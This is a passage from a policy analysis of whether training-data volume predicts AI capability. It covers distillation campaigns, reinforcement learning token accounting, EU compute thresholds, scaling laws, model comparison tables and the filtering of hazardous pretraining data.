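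By September the figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million over 14 days in July to DeepSeek. If Alibaba's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled about 300 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the 36 trillion it used for Qwen3. Even the largest campaign Anthropic has reported would therefore add little to the token count that a threshold measures.

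Some of what student models learn never enters the data set as text. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, where a grade can be a single number. Others used Claude to create tasks for their models to practice on. The teacher model can also change quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The new model's answers may have been better, but a token count would not reflect the difference.

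The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general picture in a joint advisory from September 2026. They accuse six Chinese developers of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. However, some details are doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the sources for R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. At most, GPT-5 could have contributed to later versions.

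These reports are better evidence of how much data was collected than of what effect it had. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting competitors as dependent on its models, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how good their models would be without Claude. Anthropic does say that in its own experiments, distillation greatly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student model could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities from exchanges that contained little on those subjects.

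In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut data collection by 90 to 99 percent. Even a 99 percent cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The quality of the remaining answers would matter more than their number.

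### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model produces much of its own training data:

1. The developer provides a task whose result is easy to check, such as a math problem with a known answer or a programming task with automated tests.
2. The model writes several attempts.
3. A program checks each attempt, or a separate "reward model" scores it.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

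The model can improve with very little new text because the useful information is in the scores. Suppose it solves a problem in one of 16 attempts. Training makes the model more likely to use the approach that worked, which it can then apply to similar problems. If all 16 attempts fail, a pass-or-fail score gives the model nothing to learn from, so the method works best on a model that can already solve some of the tasks.

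One example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. It started from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens and had no worked solutions to imitate. Epoch AI reports that its score on AIME 2024 rose from 10 to 71 percent in 8,000 training steps.

DeepSeek's published settings of 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question imply about 4.1 million attempts over those steps. If questions averaged 200 tokens and attempts averaged 5,000, the questions totaled about 51 million tokens, including repeats, and the attempts about 20 billion. Counting the attempts would make the reinforcement learning data about 400 times larger, but it would still add only about 0.14 percent to the pretraining token count.

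Epoch AI estimates that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used one-fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. DeepSeek's own figures suggest roughly 4 percent, with about 101,000 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and 2.66 million for pretraining. Both shares are much larger than reinforcement learning's share of tokens, partly because generating answers one token at a time uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does.

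Reinforcement learning's share of training compute has since grown at some companies. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented a chart showing roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. That year, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. Reasoning training could not keep growing that fast for long once it used about as much compute as pretraining, because total compute budgets would have to grow just as fast.

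At that scale, the definition of a token greatly affects the count. For a model with N parameters, each token in a reinforcement learning attempt takes about 2N operations to generate and 6N to train on, or 8N in total, while a pretraining token takes about 6N. If a developer pretrained a model on 15 trillion tokens and spent the same compute on reinforcement learning, the model could generate and train on about 11 trillion more. The count would then be 15 trillion if the law excluded attempts and about 26 trillion if it included them.

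### What a law could count

The simplest rule would count only the tokens the student trains on. The developer knows this number, but it leaves out everything the student inherits from its teacher.

If a law added the teacher's training tokens to the student's, a developer who distilled another company's model usually wouldn't know the total, because most leading developers disclose only that they used more than 10 trillion tokens. The sum would also count some text twice, since teacher and student have probably trained on many of the same web pages. The teacher may itself have been distilled from another model, so the total would grow with each generation. A student with 1 billion parameters that could do little more than summarize emails would still be assigned its teacher's 15 trillion tokens.

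New York's original RAISE Act avoided these calculations by covering some distilled models directly, but legislators dropped that clause. A rule based on the source of the data can cover a capable student model trained on few tokens, but the regulator has to find out where the data came from. The EU's public summary helps a little, since the European Commission requires developers to list synthetic data among their sources.

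A third approach is to count the compute used to generate the data. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act includes "synthetic data generation" in the cumulative compute that determines whether the law presumes systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what that means in practice:

| Compute used for | Counts toward the 10^25 threshold? |
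|---|---|
| Training the student | Yes |
| Training an existing model whose parameters the student starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the teacher in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 samples counts. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that directly changes the model's parameters, so the compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

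The exemption for public data is practical because developers can't always distinguish synthetic web pages from human ones. But read literally, it would also let a developer exclude the compute used to make its own synthetic data set by publishing it. When the teacher is a closed model of unknown size, a developer can't reliably calculate the compute used to generate the teacher's answers, although the Commission expects estimates to be accurate to within 30 percent.

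Epoch AI argues that leaving out the teacher's training ignores much of what determines how capable the student can become. The EU does count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which can be substantial. Epoch AI estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, though it calls Phi-4 an extreme case.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes multiplying the compute of models built from other models by up to about 10, to account for the compute the developer saved. The right factor is uncertain. In one experiment the paper cites, distilled models matched others with 60 percent less compute, which implies a factor of 2.5, while another model took one-fiftieth of the compute. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) doubted that the EU's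 term "cumulative" compute would cover the source of reasoning models' abilities unless regulators stretched its meaning. The EU's guidelines, published later, count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities as a general rule, so they probably cover attempts in reinforcement learning, but they exclude the training of teacher and reward models.

### One student under each rule

A hypothetical company wants to improve an open model with 32 billion parameters that another developer trained on 18 trillion tokens. It uses a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 3.2 million answers of 10,000 tokens each, and the company keeps the best 800,000, which total 8 billion tokens. It then trains the open model, the student, on those answers twice.

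The compute comes to:

- **Training the base model:** 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12), or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP
- **Generating the answers:** 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^9), or about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP
- **Training the student on the answers:** 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^9), or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP
- **Training the teacher:** 6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The table compares the token counts with a hypothetical threshold of 10 trillion and the compute totals with the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

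| What the law counts | Total | Side of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New unique tokens | 8 billion tokens | Below |
| New tokens seen | 16 billion tokens | Below |
| New tokens seen and the base model's tokens | 18.016 trillion tokens | Above |
| The same, plus the teacher's tokens | 33.016 trillion tokens | Above |
| Compute for training on the answers | 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP | Below |
| Cumulative compute under the EU guidelines | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Below |
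| The EU total multiplied by 10 | 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |
| The EU total plus the teacher's training | 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP | Above |

The student's 18.016 trillion tokens exceed the threshold, but so did the base model's 18 trillion. Distillation adds less than 0.1 percent to the token count and less than 1 percent to the EU's compute total, even if it doubles the student's score on a reasoning test. Only the rules that add the teacher's training or multiply the total clearly separate the student from its base model, and they would still do so if the 800,000 answers were so poor that the student learned nothing.

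Under the EU's rule for modified models, the company would probably not take on a developer's duties. Training on the answers uses about 0.09 percent of the base model's compute, far below the rule's one-third threshold.

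## Does data volume predict general capability?

Data volume predicts general capability well only when little else changes. A developer who trains the same model on more of the same text usually gets a better model, and scaling laws give a rough estimate of how much better. But released models also differ in size, data quality and training methods, and these differences often matter more than the token count. Among 12 models with published figures, neither token count nor training compute ranks the models well by capability, and release date does much better than both.

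### The Chinchilla scaling law

In the early 2020s, data volume did not indicate a model's size. OpenAI trained each of the eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Developers used extra compute mainly to make models larger, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind overturned that advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters on up to 500 billion tokens, then fitted a formula to the results:

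L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- **L** is the loss, averaged over the tokens of unseen text.
- **E** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Many different words can follow "She ordered a", so no model can always predict the next one.
- **A/N^a** is the extra loss from having only N parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- **B/D^b** is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. It shrinks as the data grows.

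The other letters are constants. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI checked them in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024). They reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that achieving them would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

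| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| a | 0.34 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| b | 0.28 | 0.366 |

Because the formula adds the two extra losses together, neither more data nor a bigger model can make up for a shortage of the other. As compute grows, the best results come from increasing model size and data together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.5 percent on the academic test MMLU. DeepMind's older Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, scored 60 percent after using about the same compute.

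If every developer used 20 training tokens per parameter, data volume would be an excellent proxy for compute. N would equal D/20, so C = 6ND would become C = 0.3D². A training set of 15 trillion tokens would then imply a model with 750 billion parameters and about 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Developers no longer keep to the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on extra data costs less to run than a larger one. Meta used about 1,900 tokens per parameter for its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and about 39 for the 405-billion-parameter one. A regulator who used the 20-to-1 ratio to infer the smaller model's size from its data volume would overestimate its training compute almost a hundredfold.

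### What extra data is worth

The corrected constants give the following predictions for models of those two sizes:

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 0.173 | 0.032 | 2.022 |
| 8 billion | 30 trillion | 0.173 | 0.025 | 2.015 |
| 8 billion | Unlimited | 0.173 | 0 | 1.990 |
| 405 billion | 15 trillion | 0.044 | 0.032 | 1.893 |

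At 15 trillion training tokens, going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters cuts the predicted loss by about 0.13, which would typically raise the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 14 percent. Doubling the smaller model's data would cut its loss by only 0.007 and raise that probability by less than 1 percent, and even unlimited data would not bring its loss down to the larger model's.

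The larger model would need only about 0.18 trillion tokens to match the smaller model's loss at 15 trillion. Two models could therefore have the same predicted loss even if one was trained on 85 times as much data as the other.

The correction to the constants matters particularly for data. With the original constants, doubling the smaller model's data would cut its loss by 0.015, about twice as much as with the corrected ones. With either set, the example applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it, since 15 trillion tokens is 30 times the largest data set that Hoffmann and colleagues used. The formula also assumes that the kind of text and the training method stay the same.

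### Twelve models with published figures

To compare models from different developers, a regulator would need a common measure of capability. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scores in the table come from Epoch AI, and the token and parameter counts come from the developers.

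Meta reported the compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B, which is part of the July 2024 release of the Llama 3 models discussed above. The other compute figures are estimates from 6ND, where N is the number of "active" parameters that a model uses on each token.

| Model | Release | Tokens seen in pretraining (trillions) | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | ECI |
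|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 15 | 8 | 8 | 0.7 | 115.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 6.3 | 125.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 15.6 | 405 | 405 | 38 | 129.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 | 109 | 17 | 4.1 | 130.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 14 | 27 | 27 | 2.3 | 130.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 22 | 400 | 17 | 2.2 | 133.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | 671 | 37 | 3.3 | 133.1 |
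| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | 36 | 235 | 22 | 4.8 | 139.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 14.8 | 671 | 37 | 3.3 | 139.7 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 3.0 | 140.6 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 | 744 | 40 | 6.8 | 146.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 30.5 | 1,000 | 32 | 5.9 | 148.2 |

Llama 4 Scout was trained on the most data but has the fourth-lowest score. Llama 4 Maverick was trained on just over half as many tokens and scored 2.5 points higher, though Epoch AI's margins of error for the two overlap. Ranking the two models by training compute also puts them in the wrong order. Maverick has almost four times as many total parameters, and Meta trained it partly on the outputs of a much larger model.

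Other models were trained on equal amounts of data but differ widely in ability. The scores of the three Llama 3.1 models span almost 14 points. Alibaba trained the whole Qwen3 family on 36 trillion tokens. According to its technical report, the base models (the versions before post-training) score about 53 percent on MMLU at 0.6 billion parameters, 77 percent at 8 billion and 88 percent at 235 billion.

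Post-training can make models with the same pretraining data and size differ in capability. DeepSeek built V3, R1 and an update to each on one base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Their scores range from 133.1 for the first V3 to 142.0 for the May 2025 version of R1.

Data volume appears to predict capability better across small models from different years, but according to the scaling law, the amount of data explains little of their improvement. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion tokens, and it scores 98.4 on the index, 17 points below Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 2 70B was also trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the scaling law predicts a clearly lower loss for it than for Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.96 against 2.02. Yet the two have about the same capability score, at 113.6 and 115.4. Better data and post-training probably explain most of the gain that the scaling law does not.

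### Counting the errors

Suppose a regulator wants to cover every model with an ECI of at least 135, roughly the level of o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. Five of the 12 models score that high: Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The table shows how four thresholds would perform. The last two are the best possible for this sample, but a regulator could find them only after seeing the scores.

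| Threshold | Covered by mistake | Missed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion tokens | Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 | 4 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Llama 3.1 405B | All five | 6 |
| 25 trillion tokens | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 | 3 |
| 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 | 4 |

A threshold of 10 trillion tokens, where the highest band in the EU's public template starts, would cover all 12 models and misclassify seven of them.

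Tokens do slightly better than compute here, but the advantage depends on the capability cutoff. If the regulator wanted to cover models with an ECI of at least 132, or at least 145, the best token and compute thresholds would make equally many errors. The sample also leaves out the most capable models, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish exact token counts. Many of those models probably used more than 10^25 FLOP, so the table is a poor test of how the EU's threshold works in practice.

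Rank correlation gives a fuller comparison because it doesn't depend on where the regulator sets the threshold. A value of 1 means two measures rank the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. Over the 12 models, the rank correlation with capability is 0.25 for tokens and 0.18 for compute. With so few models, neither value is clearly different from zero.

Release date has a rank correlation of about 0.85 with capability. The correlation for total parameters is equally high, though in this sample the newest models also tend to be the largest. Compute correlates poorly mainly because the table mixes models from different years. Without the three Llama 3.1 models, which are the oldest, the correlation for compute rises to 0.55, while the correlation for tokens falls to 0.08. The best compute threshold would then misclassify two models, and the best token threshold would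 misclassify three.

### Why newer models do more with the same data

Release date matters partly because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same inputs, which AI researchers call algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.8 each year.

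Most of this progress may work like extra data. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) divides the gain into a part that acts like additional parameters and a part that acts like additional tokens. Based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, the paper takes the parameter part to be about a tenth as large as the token part.

If the whole gain acted like extra data, a developer could use about 5.4 trillion tokens to match a result that took 15 trillion a year earlier. After three years, 0.7 trillion would be enough. A fixed token threshold would therefore miss more and more of the models with the capability it was meant to cover, and a regulator would have to lower it every year. Lowering it would also bring in many weak models, because their developers may not have adopted the better methods.

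A single annual adjustment would also be inaccurate. Davidson notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. A year of research could therefore make a token far more useful to a frontier developer than to a university laboratory.

Models can also become more capable through changes made after pretraining. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step. Epoch AI links the faster growth to three changes that came at about the same time, none of which requires more pretraining data: more reinforcement learning, more computation while answering, and reasoning written out as tokens.

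Epoch AI also found an exception, WeirdML, where progress did not speed up. Models taking this test get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools. This may be because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that kind of task. If so, the gains from post-training depend on which tasks developers choose to train models on.

### Can anyone predict benchmark scores?

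Data volume affects benchmark scores mainly through loss, so its value as a predictor depends on how closely scores follow loss. They follow it closely under controlled conditions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by training models of several sizes on different amounts of text, keeping the corpus, tokenizer and architecture the same. Models with the same loss performed about equally well on a range of tests, whether they had reached that loss through size or data.

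However, the relationship is rarely a straight line. Gundlach and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores, in which scores barely change at first as loss falls, then rise quickly, and level off at about 80 percent. They estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens with a Chinchilla formula, so the curve shows how closely scores track those inputs but does not test the formula itself.

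Small differences in accuracy can still matter for long tasks. If a task requires five correct answers in a row, a model that gets 70 percent of individual answers right succeeds about 17 percent of the time (0.7^5). A model that gets 80 percent right succeeds about 33 percent of the time, nearly twice as often.

Statistical studies of real models find that average performance across many tasks is easier to predict than performance on individual tasks. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, David Owen of Epoch AI (2024) used smaller models to predict the scores of models with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average of a large group of difficult tasks. For individual tasks, the average error was 18 points, which could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

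Emmy Liu and colleagues tested data volume more directly in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) by trying to predict the benchmark results of 92 openly available models. They first used only the number of parameters and training tokens, then added details such as the data mix and architecture. The added details improved the predictions by 3 to 28 percent, depending on the benchmark. Parameters and tokens together therefore account for much of the predictive power, but the study provides no support for using tokens alone. The share of code in the training data also mattered, and 15 to 25 percent gave the best balance between language and coding tasks.

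*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) finds that a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences in benchmark scores among about 100 public models. Within each family of models, these abilities rise steadily with compute, but families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability. Compute therefore predicts ability better within a family than across families, and a national threshold has to apply across them.

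Some critics doubt that prediction works reliably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, 2025) reexamined published results for 46 tasks. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell in only 18 of them (39 percent). In the others, it stayed flat, worsened, jumped suddenly or followed no clear trend. Seemingly minor changes to an experiment, such as measuring loss on a different set of text, could also change the trend.

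Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested one reason in 2024. A multiple-choice score depends on how a model divides its probability between the right answer and the few wrong ones offered. Suppose a model assigns 30 percent to the right answer and 25 percent to the wrong answer it ranks highest. With more training, those probabilities rise to 35 and 40 percent. The model now assigns the right answer a higher probability than before, but it gets the question wrong.

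These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Owen's averages smooth out the irregular behavior that Lourie and colleagues found in single tasks. Model size and data volume together can help a regulator estimate general capability, at least among models built in similar ways. The critics' evidence is more relevant to predicting a particular skill, and it gives little reason to trust predictions based on training inputs.

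### When everyone uses the same text

Data volume becomes less useful for predicting which frontier models are more capable as leading developers approach the limit of available text, because their models are then trained on similar amounts. In the same way, a school could not use hours of class to predict which pupils will do well in an exam if they had all attended the same number.

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that limit in *Will we run out of data?* (2024). They started from the roughly 510 trillion tokens on the part of the web that search engines index. They adjusted this figure down because only some of the text is good enough to train on, and up because developers can use good text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If past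 trends continued, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

A standard statistical formula shows what happens when a proxy varies less. Let r be the correlation between data volume and capability across all models. Let k be the spread of data volume among the leading models, as a fraction of the spread across all models. The correlation among the leading models is then

r′ = rk / √(1 − r² + r²k²)

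If r is 0.7 and k is 0.2, r′ is 0.14 / √0.53, or about 0.19. An extra token would have the same effect as before, but token count would barely help predict which of the leading models was more capable. The formula assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout, so it gives only a rough estimate of how much the correlation falls.

Among the 12 models above, published data volume varies by a factor of less than three, while compute varies by a factor of more than 50. Even Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens are only about 13 percent of the estimated limit of 300 trillion. The best text runs out much sooner, however. Li and colleagues kept only 3.8 trillion tokens from their pool of 240 trillion when they built the DataComp-LM training set.

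Token counts could keep growing even after developers run out of new public text, because they can repeat text, generate it, license private collections or add video. Two developers with the same public text could then differ mainly in what other data they used and how well they used it. A larger count might reflect valuable private data or just a few more passes over the same web pages.

### OpenAI's loss data from 2026

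Outsiders had few figures on the loss of frontier models until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The figures cover 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same private sample of OpenAI's code. Pachocki (2026) proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards.

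The chart uses log-perplexity, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token. For three tokens with probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77.

Reversing the calculation turns each loss into a typical probability for the correct token. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

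| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |

Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came in 2026. Cotra and Denain analyzed the data for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend, and METR's range is about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

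The years before the break show that capability can grow considerably without a fall in loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on Epoch AI's index rose from 126 to 153. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) makes a closer comparison, between GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

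Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer and led the 2020 study of scaling laws, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). But Kaplan also reports that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capability while barely changing the loss.

After the break, loss fell much faster, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll reports a hypothesis from three METR researchers that might explain the mismatch. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that improving at this can raise benchmark scores even when loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have relied on lower loss and better token use to different degrees at different times.

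Some of the pattern could also come from how loss was measured. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that splits the same text into fewer tokens raises it. If a model's losses on a passage add up to 900, for example, the average is 0.9 over 1,000 tokens and 1.0 over 900. An uncorrected change could have hidden progress before 2026. OpenAI also acknowledges that its sample of code is small. Anthropic's loss seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly. The two companies used different text, so their curves are not directly comparable.

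OpenAI did not publish token counts, parameter counts or compute alongside the losses, so we cannot tell from them how much data it used. Raschka would have liked to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. The faster decline could come from more data, better data, larger models, better algorithms or some combination.

Steady growth is an unlikely explanation, at least under the formula that Gundlach and colleagues use. It relates loss to compute when developers balance size and data well:

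L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

Each tenfold increase in compute (C) removes about 30 percent of the part of the loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. If effective compute grew by the same factor every year, loss would fall more slowly each year. A sudden acceleration in that fall suggests a jump in the inputs or a change in method.

In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing capacity that it had previously been unable to use. The post presents this as the default explanation that others should have to beat, but does not claim that it is certain.

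If that account is correct, the number of tokens may have changed much less than what OpenAI's models learned from them. We can't tell from OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra, because it reports only "more than 10 trillion tokens", with no upper limit.

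## Does data volume predict dangerous capability?

Data volume is a worse guide to dangerous capability than to general capability. Severe misuse requires specific knowledge and skills as well as general capability, and a model can learn much of that knowledge from a very small part of its training data. When researchers removed that part but kept the total amount of training the same, the resulting models did worse on the hazardous subject and about as well on most others. The case for a rule based on data is strongest for biological models, but the rules proposed for them depend on the type of data, not the number of tokens. For cyberattacks, practice with tasks and tools seems to matter more than the type or amount of data.

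### General ability and specific knowledge

General ability lets a model follow a long explanation, notice mistakes and adapt advice to a new situation. Specific knowledge consists of facts and methods that few documents describe. Someone seeking a model's help with a biological weapon would need both, and probably also practical skill at working through a long series of steps.

More data of almost any kind can improve a model's general ability a little, but its specific knowledge depends much more on whether the training set contains the right documents than on volume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some types of data contribute disproportionately to dangerous capabilities, giving the example of a model trained on virology papers.

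Documents about hazardous subjects barely affect a token count. Suppose 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token corpus deals with a hazardous subject. If the developer deletes that material, 14.985 trillion tokens remain, which is still 15 trillion when rounded to the two significant figures that the EU's AI Office can ask for.

### Removing hazardous text from language models

Researchers measure how much the content of training data matters by training two otherwise identical models, one on the full data set and one on a filtered version. Two teams have tried this with weapons-related knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) covers biology and comes from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes from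 Anthropic and covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Other studies, such as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) and *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), use medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons, because small models have too little knowledge of weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference.

| Study | Largest model | Data removed | Target subject | Other subjects |
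|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 8.4 percent of pretraining documents | Chance-level score in one test format | No observed loss |
| Chen and colleagues | Not published | Not published | Score fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where chance is 25 | No significant loss |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters | Medical words and phrases | Near chance on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
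| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | 1.03 billion parameters | 20 percent of tokens | Clearly worse at medical questions | Some loss in biology, little elsewhere |

O'Brien and colleagues automatically flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology. Their strictest filter deleted all flagged documents, which removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. They trained every model on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models went through their remaining text slightly more than once to make up for what was missing. A count of tokens seen would therefore be the same for all the models.

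The test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The researchers found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, while their unfiltered model scored only about 50, so they made two stricter versions. In one, the model had to judge each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall.

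The effect in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance on questions about weapons and the filtered model 5.8, a reduction of one third. Both data sets contained the same number of examples because the researchers drew the filtered one from a larger pool. Anthropic did not say how much data it removed, so the result cannot show how the effect depends on the share deleted.

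Chen and colleagues also found that hazardous text is hard to identify reliably. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model that followed written instructions. But when they added a check by such a model to their pretraining filter, the model trained on the filtered data knew slightly more about weapons than one trained without any filter. This is probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents. A law based on the content of training data would depend on classifiers like these.

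### Why content matters more in larger models

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier marked medical words and phrases, and the most effective version of their method replaced each marked token with a placeholder that the model was not trained to predict. The placeholder still takes up a position in the text, so the number of tokens processed need not fall.

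Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The researchers trained each model at the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, and at a fixed ratio, compute grows with the square of the token count. A 7,000-fold difference in compute therefore corresponds to a difference in data of about √7,000, or 84-fold. The filtered model was trained on roughly 36 billion tokens, but it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model would after training on about 430 million.

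The gap was much narrower in smaller models. Small models learn little medicine even from the full data set, so filtering out medical documents affects them less than it affects larger models, which can learn a great deal from the same documents. If this pattern holds for frontier models, a token count would be most misleading for the models that regulators worry about most, but the experiments only tested much smaller models.

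### What filtering does not prevent

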